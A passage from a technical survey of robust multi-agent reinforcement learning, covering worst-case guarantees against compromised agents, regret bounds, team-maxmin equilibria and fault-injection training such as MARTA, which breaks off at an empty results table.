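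Without rectangularity, the problem is much harder. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that for general sets of models, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, and the best policies may have to randomise and depend on the history. A limit of three overwrites per episode, for example, would break rectangularity, because an overwrite used in one state is no longer available in another. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, discusses a "lightning does not strike twice" set among the non-rectangular ones. Adding the number of remaining overwrites to the state would formally restore rectangularity, but the team couldn't observe that number.

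### What the attacker gains by seeing the plan

In this made-up game, agent 2 is compromised and an episode has two steps. The first step earns a reward and leaves the site either clear or blocked. The second step adds 4 points if the site is clear and 1 if it is blocked, whatever the agents do.

| | Agent 2 executes 0 | Agent 2 executes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 4, then clear: 8 in total | 1, then blocked: 2 in total |
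| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 2, then blocked: 3 in total | 2, then clear: 6 in total |

An attacker that sees the plan plays 1 when agent 1 plays 0, and 0 when agent 1 plays 1. Agent 1 can therefore guarantee 2 by playing 0 or 3 by playing 1. It should play 1, which makes v* 3. Tossing a coin would guarantee only 2.5.

Now suppose the attacker cannot see the plan but may still know the team's policy, including its probabilities. If agent 1 always plays 1, the attacker can still limit the team to 3. But if agent 1 plays 0 with probability p, the team expects 3 + 5p when the attacker plays 0 and 6 − 4p when it plays 1. These are equal at p = 1/3, where the team is guaranteed an expected 14/3, or about 4.67. Keeping the result of the draw secret therefore raises the guarantee by about 1.67 points, over half of what the team can guarantee against an insider. The attacker can limit the team to exactly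 14/3 by randomising too, playing 0 with probability 4/9.

A blind attacker has to use the same mixture of overwrites for every plan that the team might draw in a state. It can't combine the worst response to 0 with the worst response to 1. Its choices in different states remain independent, so the set of models is s-rectangular, a weaker property than (s, a)-rectangularity. The recursion becomes

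V_h(s) = max min Σ p(a) λ(u) G_h(s, a, u)

where p is the team's distribution over plans, λ is the attacker's distribution over overwrites, and the sum runs over all pairs of a and u. G_h(s, a, u) is the expected reward plus the value of the next state. Each state is now a small zero-sum game, and von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that its value is the same whichever side commits to its probabilities first. Sun and Wang prove that randomised policies that depend only on the state and the step are enough for the team. Grand-Clément links the two kinds of rectangularity to two classes of stochastic game. The (s, a)-rectangular models correspond to games of perfect information, in which players take turns as in chess, and the s-rectangular ones to concurrent games, in which they move at once as in rock-paper-scissors.

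A real compromised agent might see its own order but not its teammates' orders, which falls between these two models. If the controller draws each agent's action independently, the compromised agent learns nothing about the others' actions from its own order, so it is no better off than an agent that sees no orders. But healthy agents often need to share a random choice, such as which door to go through. Since the controller doesn't know which agent is compromised, it has to send that choice to all of them, and the compromised agent learns where the others are going.

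### Security regret and the response gap

Using the recursions requires knowing B and the environment. A team that knows neither has to learn from its K episodes, and standard methods for robust Markov decision processes don't fit this situation. They typically start from data generated by an undisturbed system and assume that the true system lies within a set of known shape around the undisturbed one. Here, the team may have no undisturbed data. The attacker selects the distribution that produces each outcome, and the team can't tell how much of a bad result is due to the attacker and how much to the environment.

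Let π_k be the team's policy in episode k, and m_k its expected return given what the attacker actually does in that episode. Sun and Wang measure learning with three sums over the K episodes:

- Security regret = Σ [v* − W(π_k)]
- Return regret = Σ [v* − m_k]
- Response gap D_K = Σ [m_k − W(π_k)]

Security regret measures how vulnerable the team's policies were, whether or not anybody exploited the weakness. Return regret measures how far the team's expected earnings fell short of v*. The response gap measures how much milder the attacker was than it could have been. In each episode,

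v* − W(π_k) = [v* − m_k] + [m_k − W(π_k)]

because m_k cancels. Summing over episodes gives

security regret = return regret + D_K

The response gap is never negative, because the attacker can't do more damage than its worst-case response would. Return regret can be negative if the attacker does less damage than it could. In the two-step game above, with an attacker that sees the plan, the terms for a single episode are as follows.

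| Agent 1 plays | Attacker plays | Return | Return regret | Response gap | Security regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | −5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the team's plan earns the highest return in the game, but the attacker could cut that return to 2 at any time. A team that looked only at its return would have no reason to change its plan.

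If the attacker always comes within ε of its worst response, the response gap is at most Kε, so low return regret implies low security regret. Steady behaviour doesn't give the same guarantee, because an attacker that never changes may be harmless in every episode. To keep doing its worst, an attacker may have to change whenever the team does.

### An attacker that holds back

The team never observes the response gap, and Sun and Wang prove that no learning algorithm can keep it small. Their proof uses two one-step games with a single state. Each game has two agents with two actions each, and agent 2 is compromised. The games differ only in what happens when agent 2 executes action 1.

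| | Agent 2 executes 0, either game | Agent 2 executes 1, game 0 | Agent 2 executes 1, game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The team can guarantee a reward of 1 in each game by having agent 1 play 0 in game 0 and play 1 in game 1, so v* is 1 in both.

Now suppose the attacker executes 0 in every episode. The team then receives 1 in both games, whatever it does. Because the observations are identical, any algorithm chooses its actions with the same probabilities in both games. Let p_k be the probability that agent 1 plays 0 in episode k. The policy's security value is p_k in game 0 and 1 − p_k in game 1, so its security regret for the episode is 1 − p_k in game 0 and p_k in game 1. The regrets in the two games add up to 1 per episode and K over K episodes, so the expected security regret is at least K/2 in at least one game. The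 return regret is zero in both games, so the security regret consists entirely of response gap.

Neither knowing that agent 2 is compromised nor exploring better would help the team, because no action by agent 1 reveals what would happen if agent 2 executed action 1. The team cannot learn about an attacker's worst behaviour while the attacker holds back.

The theorem concerns the team's exposure to an attack, not how much damage the attack does. If the attacker in these games finally executes 1, a team that guessed wrongly loses one point, notices the lower reward and can switch. That loss is small here, but it would be serious if a single failure could wreck the equipment. The theorem also applies only when the team has to learn in deployment, with the compromised agent already in place. In a simulator, or with a trusted substitute for agent 2, the team could find out which game it is in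 by executing (0, 1) once. The training methods of Klima and colleagues rely on this kind of access, because their learner knows which action it executed.

### A learner that tests guarantees

Sun and Wang also give an algorithm whose return regret grows more slowly than K against any attacker of this type. It searches for guarantees that are consistent with its experience, without trying to identify the compromised agents or reconstruct their actions. Each guarantee, or certificate, covers one step of the episode. It consists of a recommended joint action and a number c(s) for each state s, and a value v(s′) for each possible next state s′. It is correct if, whenever the team plans the recommended action in s, the expected reward plus the expected value of v(s′) is at least c(s), whatever the attacker does. The certificates built from the true robust values V_h are correct, and a team that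 had them could play optimally. Because a certificate covers only the actions it recommends, the algorithm doesn't have to learn the worst case for every action.

The overall method comes from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), which studies learners facing an adversary that may choose any outcome distribution from an unknown set. Each episode has three stages.

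1. **Predict.** The algorithm keeps a weight for every certificate on a fine grid of possible numbers, and uses the weights to predict the outcomes of any policy the team might run.
2. **Choose.** It picks a probability distribution over policies. Whichever of the certificates still compatible with the data are true, these policies should either earn nearly what the certificates promise or produce evidence that tells them apart from the current predictions.
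3. **Update.** The team draws a policy, runs it for an episode and adjusts the weights.

A certificate gains weight when the outcome was less likely under the algorithm's prediction than under the nearest prediction that satisfies the certificate. The algorithm chooses its predictions so that the expected total weight does not grow. A correct certificate would gain weight steadily if the predictions kept violating it, but its weight can never exceed the total. This limits the total prediction error to roughly the logarithm of the number of certificates.

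The main improvement on the earlier method comes from that logarithm. A direct adaptation of Appel and Kosoy's market uses a separate certificate for each state at each step, and each certificate has its own list of S next-state values. This makes HS certificates with about S numbers each, and an error of order HS². Sun and Wang let all states at a step share one list, which reduces the error to order HS.

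### The regret bound

The resulting bound on expected security regret is

114 H² S √(AKΛ) + E[D_K]

where

- H is the number of steps in an episode
- S is the number of states
- A is the number of joint actions
- K is the number of episodes
- Λ = ln(128 H² A (K+1)² K⁴), which grows only logarithmically
- E[D_K] is the expected response gap

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term is H²S√(AK). It comes from

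H √(HSA · HS · K) = H²S√(AK)

where the H in front is the largest possible return, HSA reflects how hard it is to choose informative policies, and HS is the prediction error. With Appel and Kosoy's HS² in place of HS, the bound would be larger by a factor of √S.

The first term alone bounds the expected return regret, however the attacker behaves. In the long run, the team's average return therefore comes arbitrarily close to v* or exceeds it, even if the attacker conceals its worst behaviour. The average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes. However, the team can't be sure that its policy is safe unless the attacker has shown what it can do.

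The constants in the regret bound are large. No policy can lose more than H per episode, so regret over K episodes cannot exceed HK. For a one-step game with one state and two agents with two actions each, the bound's first term falls below this trivial limit only after about 5 million episodes. For a task the size of the puddle grid, with 100 states, four joint actions and 20 steps, this takes about 40 trillion episodes. The algorithm may learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

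*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that matching the best policy in hindsight is statistically hard when the opponent's actions are hidden. It instead compares the learner's return with the value of the game, and the learner's regret by this measure grows as K^(2/3). The opponent moves at the same time as the learner, but Sun and Wang split each step into two turns to extend the result to an attacker that sees the plan. The converted bound is of order H²S^(1/3)A^(2/3)K^(2/3), and it requires the attacker to follow a rule within each episode that depends only on the step, the state and the plan. This bound grows faster with K than the rate above, but apart from constants and logarithms it is smaller until K reaches about S⁴/A, or 25 million episodes for 100 states and four joint actions. The method is also much simpler, with one small learning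 routine for each state and step.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) improved the rate to √K for opponents that never change, but not for the worst case. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, a later paper by the same group (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), traces the difficulty to opponents that start causing losses after a long harmless period. Suppose an opponent is harmless for 990,000 episodes and then causes a loss of 1 in a certain state in each of the next 10,000. At the end, a running average still puts the loss in that state at 0.01, so decisions earlier in the episode rely on a figure that is far too low. Giving recent episodes more weight shortens the delay but makes the estimates noisier. Liu, Luo and colleagues reach √K by checking the estimates for single states against the loss over the whole episode. Their opponent moves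 simultaneously, so the result applies to the blind attacker, which Sun and Wang's bound does not cover, provided that the attacker fixes its rule for each state and step before the episode begins.

### Obstacles to using the learner

Computation is the main obstacle. The bound assumes a planning oracle, a routine that solves the "choose" stage to within 1/K² of the optimum. Sun and Wang give no polynomial-time method for this, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √K regret in their setting. Liu, Luo and colleagues' algorithm is also computationally inefficient. Even keeping the weights is impossible for all but the smallest problems, because a certificate recommends one of A joint actions in each of S states. With 100 states and four joint actions, the recommendations alone can be chosen in 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways.

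Large teams are also a problem, because √A is already about 3,100 for ten agents with five actions each. The bound applies to continuous states, such as the positions and speeds of real robots, only if they are first divided into a finite number of cells, which makes S very large.

The model also assumes a single controller that observes the full state and commands every agent, so it doesn't cover agents that decide separately using only local observations. The controller must be secure, and the states and rewards it observes must be genuine. The compromised group must also stay the same for all K episodes. If an attacker releases one agent and takes over another, the proof no longer applies, and the guarantees the team has learned to rely on may no longer hold.

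## What a team of separate decision-makers can guarantee

Sun and Wang's controller draws a joint action and tells each agent its part. Most trained teams have no such controller after deployment, so their agents make random choices independently. This independence can lower the return the team can guarantee, even if every agent sees the full state.

### Private coins and shared coins

Suppose two healthy agents and one compromised agent each choose heads or tails at the same time. The team scores 1 if the healthy agents agree and the compromised agent differs from them, and 0 otherwise. The attacker knows the healthy agents' policies but can't see how their random choices turn out.

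A fixed plan guarantees nothing, because the attacker can copy it. If the two healthy agents both follow a shared coin toss that the attacker can't see, they always agree and the attacker differs from them half the time, so the team guarantees 1/2. The team can't guarantee more, because an attacker that tosses its own fair coin matches any agreeing pair half the time.

Now suppose the healthy agents toss separate coins, which show heads with probabilities p and q. If the attacker plays tails, the team scores with probability pq. If it plays heads, the team scores with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these two numbers is

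p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) ≤ 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

so the smaller one is at most 1/4. Two fair coins reach this limit. The team loses half of its guarantee because separate coins disagree half the time.

The result also depends on who commits first. If the attacker has to announce its probability of heads first, the healthy agents can both play the side it is less likely to choose. They then score at least 1/2 without randomizing.

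| | Team commits first (max min) | Attacker commits first (min max) |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared coin** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Private coins** | 1/4 | 1/2 |

With a shared coin, the order of the maximum and minimum makes no difference, as von Neumann's minimax theorem predicts. The theorem requires that each side can mix its strategies freely. Two agents with private coins can't do this, because a half-and-half mixture of "both heads" and "both tails" requires a shared coin. For them, a calculation that puts the minimum first would give a value twice what they can guarantee. Whether each side can mix freely is also a question for the game of switching faults on and off that Mguni and colleagues study, for which they claim a minimax theorem.

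A designer could give the healthy agents a shared coin by loading the same list of random numbers into every agent before deployment. But a compromised agent would know the numbers too, just as it would if a controller sent its random choice to everyone. It could then hold the team to 0, which is less than the team can guarantee with private coins.

Sharing a secret between two agents is also risky if the designer doesn't know who will be compromised. Suppose agents 1 and 2 share a secret coin and agent 3 tosses its own. If agent 3 is compromised, the team gets 1/2. If agent 1 is compromised, it knows what agent 2 will play and copies it, so the team gets 0. If each agent instead tosses its own private coin, the team gets at least 1/4 whichever agent is compromised.

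### The team-maxmin equilibrium

The general theory of such teams goes back to *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997), which considers a team facing a single adversary. The team's members can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during play. A team-maxmin profile gives each member its own probabilities over actions, chosen to maximize the team's worst-case expected payoff. In the coin game, each of the two members flips a fair coin.

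Von Stengel and Koller proved that every finite game of this kind has a team-maxmin profile, and that the adversary always has a strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium with it, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. No other equilibrium of the game gives the team a higher payoff.

In the coin game's equilibrium, the adversary also tosses a fair coin. If it favoured heads, either healthy agent could gain by always playing tails. The two healthy agents could still gain by changing together, since "both tails" scores 1/2 against a fair coin. But if they committed to that plan, the adversary would switch to tails and they would score 0.

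*On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the result to infinite sets of actions, under conditions on the payoff. Its proof shows why the result concerns changes by one member at a time. If every member moves a small step of size δ away from its team-maxmin strategy, the payoff changes by roughly the sum of the effects of each step taken alone, because the additional effects of members moving together are of order δ². The minimax theorem applies to this sum because each term involves only one member's choice. So if the adversary had no single strategy that stopped every member from gaining alone, some small joint step would raise the team's guarantee. That is impossible because the guarantee is already at its maximum.

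Other equilibria can be much worse. If all three agents in the coin game always play heads, the team scores 0. A healthy agent that switches to tails only creates a disagreement, so neither healthy agent can improve the score alone. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) proves that the ratio of the team-maxmin payoff to the worst equilibrium payoff can be infinite, even with two teammates, two actions each and payoffs of 0 or 1.

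They also work out how much a team can lose by randomising independently. With t healthy agents, m actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, a shared source of randomness can multiply the guarantee by up to m^(t−1). For the coin game, this limit is 2, which matches the gap found above. The limit grows quickly with more agents and actions. Suppose four healthy agents and one compromised agent each pick one of five doors, and the team scores 1 only if all five pick the same door. The healthy agents guarantee 1/5 with shared randomness but only 1/625 with private randomness, which is 125 times less.

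The proof of the upper limit shows how to turn a coordinated plan into an independent one. One member plays each action with the same overall probability as in the coordinated plan. Every other member chooses with equal probability among the actions it uses in the coordinated plan. The resulting plan guarantees at least the coordinated value divided by m^(t−1).

### Why the best guarantee is hard to compute

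Linear programming finds the best coordinated plan in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of teammates. The best independent plan, called a team-maxmin equilibrium, is much harder to find because the team's payoff contains products of the members' probabilities, which a linear program can't handle. Finding this equilibrium is FNP-hard, so an efficient general method almost certainly doesn't exist. According to Basilico and colleagues, approximating the team's value to within 3/m² is also hard, even for two teammates and payoffs of 0 or 1.

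One method tries every combination of strategies from a grid fine enough to guarantee a chosen accuracy. For two teammates with ten actions each and an error of at most 0.1, it has to check more than 2⁸⁷ combinations (about 10²⁶).

In *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) study an easier problem, which is to find any approximate Nash equilibrium, whether or not it is the best one for the team. Team members with a shared reward face one known adversary in a stochastic game with discounted rewards. All players see the state and choose their actions independently.

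Their algorithm, IPGMax, repeats two steps.

1. The adversary finds its best response to the team's current policies.
2. Each team member adjusts its own policy slightly in the direction that improves the team's return against that response.

After enough rounds, the algorithm picks one of the team policies from those rounds, for example at random, and solves a linear program to find an adversary policy that forms an equilibrium with it. Having the adversary play a best response in each round matters because simpler schemes, in which all players learn by gradient steps, can fail to converge even in team games with two actions per player.

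The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the total number of actions, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε, where ε is the most that any player could still gain by changing only its own policy. The total adds up each agent's actions, so ten agents with five actions each contribute 50, whereas a method that treated the team as a single player would have to handle every joint action. The bound assumes that the algorithm can simulate the adversary's environment efficiently, which may be difficult for a large team.

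Polynomial time can still be very long. The number of rounds in the algorithm is proportional to S⁸/[ε⁴(1 − γ)¹²], where S is the number of states, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes 10,000 times as many rounds. For 100 states, six actions in total, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 7 × 10³⁷ rounds if a further constant, which depends on the game, is set to 1. The algorithm may need far fewer in practice, but the guarantee is only of theoretical interest.

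The larger problem is that the equilibrium may be bad. If IPGMax starts the coin game with both healthy agents always playing heads, the adversary responds with heads, neither healthy agent can improve the score alone, and the algorithm never changes their policies. A small random change to the starting policies would avoid this outcome in this game. In general, however, an efficient method for finding the best equilibrium is unlikely to exist, because the problem is FNP-hard. A designer can still find the return that a finished policy guarantees by computing the adversary's best response to it.

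### Several attackers at once

If one attacker controls several agents and coordinates them perfectly, they are equivalent to a single adversary with more actions. Three compromised agents with five actions each give that adversary 125 joint actions, which IPGMax can handle. Perfect coordination seems the right case to prepare for, since compromised agents that coordinate can do anything uncoordinated ones can.

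*Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) studies adversaries that act independently, each with a payoff that depends on its own action and the team's but not on what the other adversaries do. The number of rounds needed to reach an approximate equilibrium is then polynomial in the total number of actions on both sides, again divided by ε⁴, and doesn't grow exponentially with the number of adversaries. The result covers only one-step games. It applies to rangers protecting a park from several unconnected poachers, but not to a team with two hijacked robots at opposite ends of the same crate, where the damage depends on what both do. If the adversaries form a second team with a common payoff but can't coordinate their choices, computing even an approximate equilibrium is intractable in general.

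### When any k of n agents may be corrupted

In all of these games, the team knows who the adversary is. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its threat model, an attacker can corrupt any group of up to k of the n agents at deployment and make them behave in any way. The designer knows k but not the group, and has to train policies that work whichever agents are corrupted.

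Their solution concept is the adversarially robust Nash equilibrium. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires each agent's policy to be a best reply to the policies the other agents are supposed to follow. The robust version also accounts for corrupted agents that don't follow theirs. For a team with a shared reward, a natural way to write the quantity at stake is

W_k(π) = min min E[return when group C executes u and everyone else follows π]

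where the first minimum is over groups C of at most k agents and the second is over the attacker's behaviour u. The team is then in a robust equilibrium if no agent can raise W_k by changing its own policy alone.

Nika and colleagues prove that an adversarially robust Nash equilibrium exists in every general-sum Markov game, where agents may have different rewards. When agents share a reward, existence is fairly easy to see, because no agent can improve on a joint policy that maximises W_k. With different rewards, there is no single quantity to maximise, so existence needs a separate proof.

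As in the coin game, an equilibrium can have a poor guarantee. In the crate game with k = 1, the plan "A lifts, B waits" guarantees only −18, while "A pushes, B lifts" guarantees −6. Neither robot can raise the first plan's guarantee by changing its own action, because an attacker can corrupt that robot and make it take its original action anyway.

Nika and colleagues offer two ways to compute robust policies. One is a proof-of-concept method that works from a model of the environment, and they prove that it converges under standard assumptions. The other, Adversarially Robust Training (ART), is meant for practical use. Each agent learns independently, taking noisy gradient steps that raise the return for the agents being defended and lower it for the attacker. The convergence proof covers only the model-based method, so the evidence for ART is experimental. They report that ART improved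 resilience both in purely cooperative environments and in environments that mix cooperation with competition.

The known-adversary theory can also cover unknown victims if the attacker may choose new ones at every step. The adversary's action then specifies the k victims and their actions, which makes the problem an ordinary adversarial team Markov game. For twelve agents with five actions each, the adversary has 66 × 25 = 1,650 actions when k is 2, but about 2.5 million when k is 5. If the victims stay the same for the whole episode, their identity is part of the state that the team can't see, so the theory no longer applies directly. A guarantee against changing victims still covers fixed ones, because the attacker could always choose the same victims, but it may be needlessly cautious.

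### The price of covering every group

The number of non-empty groups with at most k members out of n is

C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents from n. For 50 agents and k = 5, this is about 2.4 million. Checking only the groups of exactly k helps little, although it is enough because an attacker can let some of its victims behave as planned. It still leaves 2.1 million groups. A method such as RoM-Q, which solves a small problem for every possible group of victims, soon becomes impractical. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) runs into the same obstacle when a server combines predictions from many clients, an unknown group of which may be malicious, and describes training against every choice of group as intractable.

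Covering every group also lowers the team's nominal return. Suppose a designer divides a site into sectors and assigns each of twelve drones to map one sector. The finished map is worth one point per sector, because smaller sectors show more detail, but it is worthless if any sector is missing. Corrupted drones map nothing, the others can't change sector in flight, and the attacker sees the assignment before choosing which drones to corrupt. To survive k corrupted drones, the plan needs k + 1 drones in every sector.

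| k | Groups of up to k drones | Best guaranteed return, victims unknown | Best guaranteed return, victims known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 78 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 298 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 1,585 | 2 | 7 |

A team that trusts every drone would use twelve sectors and get a return of 12, but one corrupted drone would reduce this to 0. Preparing for a single unknown failure halves the return to 6, even if the failure never happens. Going from k = 3 to k = 5 gives the designer five times as many groups to consider but lowers the return by only one more point, so the loss isn't proportional to the number of groups.

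Shared randomness can recover some of the loss if the attacker must choose which agents to corrupt before the team randomizes. With two corrupted drones, the team can use six sectors and secretly assign two random drones to each. The corrupted drones end up in the same sector with probability 1/11, so the team earns about 5.5 on average, compared with 4 for the fixed plan. If every drone picked a sector independently and uniformly at random, the team would average at most about 3.1, which it would reach by using four sectors.

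Most of the loss in this example comes from not knowing which drones are corrupted. Agents that can act on clues during an episode may recover part of that loss. Li, Guo and colleagues use a Bayesian equilibrium for this purpose.

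## Choosing which agent fails, and when, during training

The κ-operator prepares a team for faults that occur at a fixed rate, and Nika and colleagues prepare one for every group that an attacker might corrupt. A learning algorithm can instead search for the most damaging faults, and the team can train on those. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this approach called MARTA, for Multi-Agent Robust Training Algorithm. The work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*.

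### One step of training

MARTA adds two learners to the team of N agents. The Switcher decides whether an agent fails and which one, and the Adversary controls the failed agent. Both are used only during training.

1. The team's policies propose a joint action a. The Adversary proposes a faulty action fᵢ for every agent i.
2. The Switcher picks a number from 0 to N, where 0 means that nobody fails and i means that agent i does.
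3. The simulator executes a if nobody fails, and (fᵢ, a₋ᵢ) if agent i does. The other agents' planned actions, a₋ᵢ, go ahead unchanged.
4. The team receives the reward r and the Adversary receives −r. The Switcher also receives −r, and pays a cost c if it caused a fault.
5. The team, the Switcher and the Adversary all learn from the stored experience, and the loop repeats.

The main version of MARTA trains both the team and the Adversary with QMIX, which uses a small network to combine the agents' individual Q-functions into a joint one. VDN, a simpler method, adds them up. The Switcher is an ordinary single-agent learner with N + 1 actions. MARTA can run on top of QMIX, VDN or another base learner without changes to that learner's networks.

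The Adversary comes in two kinds. The first picks actions uniformly at random, as an agent with a broken sensor might. The second favours harmful actions. In the experiments, it is more likely to pick an action the more damage that action is expected to do, so it usually picks a bad action but not always the worst one.

### When a fault is worth its cost

The Switcher chooses its policy to maximise

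v_S = −E Σ γᵗ [ Rₜ + c · Fₜ ]

where Rₜ is the team's reward at step t, and Fₜ is 1 if the Switcher causes a fault at that step and 0 otherwise. The best policy causes a fault only in states where

(value without a fault) − (value with the most harmful fault) > c

Both values include everything that happens later in the episode.

Suppose robots A and B carry goods across an open floor, up a ramp and through a doorway. The first two columns of numbers give the return the team loses if one robot fails for one step in each place.

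| | Loss if A fails | Loss if B fails | c = 0.5 | c = 3 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open floor** | 1 | 0.2 | A fails | no fault | no fault |
| **Ramp** | 5 | 4 | A fails | A fails | no fault |
| **Doorway** | 2 | 7 | B fails | B fails | B fails |

As c approaches zero, the Switcher attacks wherever it can do any harm, and such constant opposition tends to make teams overly cautious. In the Traffic Junction task, where agents cross intersections on a grid without colliding, larger values of c led to fewer faults. Mguni and colleagues report that the Switcher concentrated faults in the entry, junction and exit regions, where one fault can disrupt the agents further along.

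The losses change as the team learns. Suppose that going through the doorway together earns 12, or 5 if B fails, while going one at a time earns 10, or 8 under the worst fault. With c = 3, the Switcher makes B fail when the team goes together, because the loss of 7 exceeds c, and the team earns 5. When the team goes one at a time, a fault would reduce its reward by only 2, so the Switcher doesn't cause one and the team earns 10. With c = 8, no fault at the doorway reduces the reward by more than c, so the team goes through together and never learns what to do if B fails there.

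So c sets the size of loss below which the team doesn't prepare. It doesn't account for how often a fault happens in practice. The Switcher has as much incentive to trigger a fault that destroys a robot once in a million steps as one that does so every hour, whereas the κ-operator would weight the two by their probabilities. Because c is in units of reward, a designer who doubles all the rewards also has to double c to get the same faults.

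### A fixed number of faults

Since a sensible value of c may not be obvious, Mguni and colleagues also offer MARTA-B, which limits the Switcher to n faults. The number of faults left, y, becomes part of the state. Leaving out the cost c, the value of a state is

V(s, y) = min{ max E[R + γV(s′, y)], min max E[R + γV(s′, y − 1)] }

The first term is the value without a fault. In the second term, the minimum is over the failed agent and its action, and the maximum is over the other agents' actions. The second term applies only while y is positive.

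Suppose that on the robots' route losses add up, γ is 1, and the Switcher can take 5 points with a fault on the ramp and 7 with one at the doorway. With one fault, it waits for the doorway, and with two, it attacks at both places. If the robots reach the doorway only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 points on average, so a Switcher with one fault left should attack on the ramp. Under a budget, the Switcher therefore has to weigh a fault now against the later fault it would give up, whose value changes from state to state.

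The counter y is needed because, under a budget, earlier faults in an episode limit later ones, unlike in Sun and Wang's model. A deployed team can't observe y, yet the convergence theorem for MARTA-B allows the team's policy to depend on it. The definition is unclear about what the budget covers. The printed constraint adds up faults over all training episodes, while the counter runs over the steps of one episode. A budget for all of training could run out early and leave the team to finish training without faults. The experiments vary c but not the budget.

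### What the convergence theorems cover

The theorems concern an operator that updates a table of values:

T v(s) = min{ c + min max Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), max Q(s, a) }

where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′. The inner minimum runs over the failed agent i and its action aᵢ, and the maximum beside it over the other agents' actions.

As with the κ-operator, each update multiplies the distance between any two tables by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to a single fixed point. The printed proof also includes the claim that the value with a fault in one table and the value without a fault in another differ by at most γ times the distance between the tables. This can't be right, because for two identical tables it would mean that faults never change the value. The contraction doesn't depend on this claim.

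Mguni and colleagues extend the result to a version of Q-learning that learns from single noisy steps. It converges with probability one if it stores its values in a table. They also prove that learning converges with linear function approximation, where the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. The error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error possible with those features, or about seven times for γ = 0.99. Neither theorem applies to the neural networks used in the experiments, or to agents that see only part of the state.

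The operator also differs from the training loop in that it adds c to the value that the healthy agents maximise, although the team never receives c in training. Suppose that one plan earns 10 normally and 5 under a fault, and another earns 7 and 6. With c = 3, the Switcher attacks the first plan and leaves the second alone, so the team earns 5 from the first and 7 from the second. Adding c raises the first plan's value to 5 + 3 = 8, which wrongly makes it look better than the second.

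### Does it matter who commits first?

Mguni and colleagues also claim a minimax theorem, namely that the value of the game is the same whether the Switcher or the team commits to its policy first. In symbols, where g is the Switcher's policy and π the team's,

min_g max_π v = max_π min_g v

The appendix doesn't prove this. It proves that T has a single fixed point, but T always puts the minimum outside and lets the healthy agents respond to the fault. The proof therefore doesn't establish what the team can guarantee if it has to choose first. The paper also defines a team policy as a separate policy for each agent, so the agents randomize independently, and for such teams the order can matter.

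In the heads-or-tails game, a simple test, the team scores 1 if agents 1 and 2 agree and agent 3 differs from them. The Switcher may take over any one agent for a penalty of 0.05. The values below are the team's score plus any penalty the Switcher incurs, which is the quantity in T.

| What the players know | Value if the team commits first |
|---|---|
| **Healthy agents see the fault before they act, as in T** | 1 |
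| **Neither side sees the other's actions, and the agents share a secret coin** | 0.55 |
| **Neither side sees the other's actions, and the agents toss private coins** | at most 0.30 |
| **The Switcher sees both sides' proposed actions, as in MARTA's description** | 0.05 |

In the first row, if the Adversary makes agent 3 play heads, the other two both play tails and still score 1, so the Switcher gains nothing from a fault. In the last row, the Switcher can ruin any plan that would otherwise score. The private-coin row contradicts the claimed exchange, because the same team would get 0.55 if the Switcher and Adversary had to commit first.

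The exchange would hold, with the value that T computes, if, before choosing its own action, every healthy agent knew the full state, which agent had failed and what that agent was doing. The players would then take turns. The best reply would be a fixed joint action, and each healthy agent could work out its own part without any randomness.

If the agents and the adversary act at the same time, the agents need a shared source of randomness. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), enough communication between teammates would raise their guarantee to the value of the ordinary two-player game. MARTA's deployed agents act separately on local observations, without being told about faults. The training may still produce good policies, but the theorems don't show that they are the best possible against the worst faults.

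### Results with injected faults

The tests cover three environments besides Traffic Junction. In Level-Based Foraging, agents often have to collect a piece of food together. In SimpleTag, pursuers chase an evader. The StarCraft tasks are small battles between groups of soldiers. Teams have three to eight agents, and at each step one agent fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.6, depending on the task. The table gives the average attacked return over three training runs and the standard deviation between runs.

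| | QMIX | With MARTA | Gain | VDN | With MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
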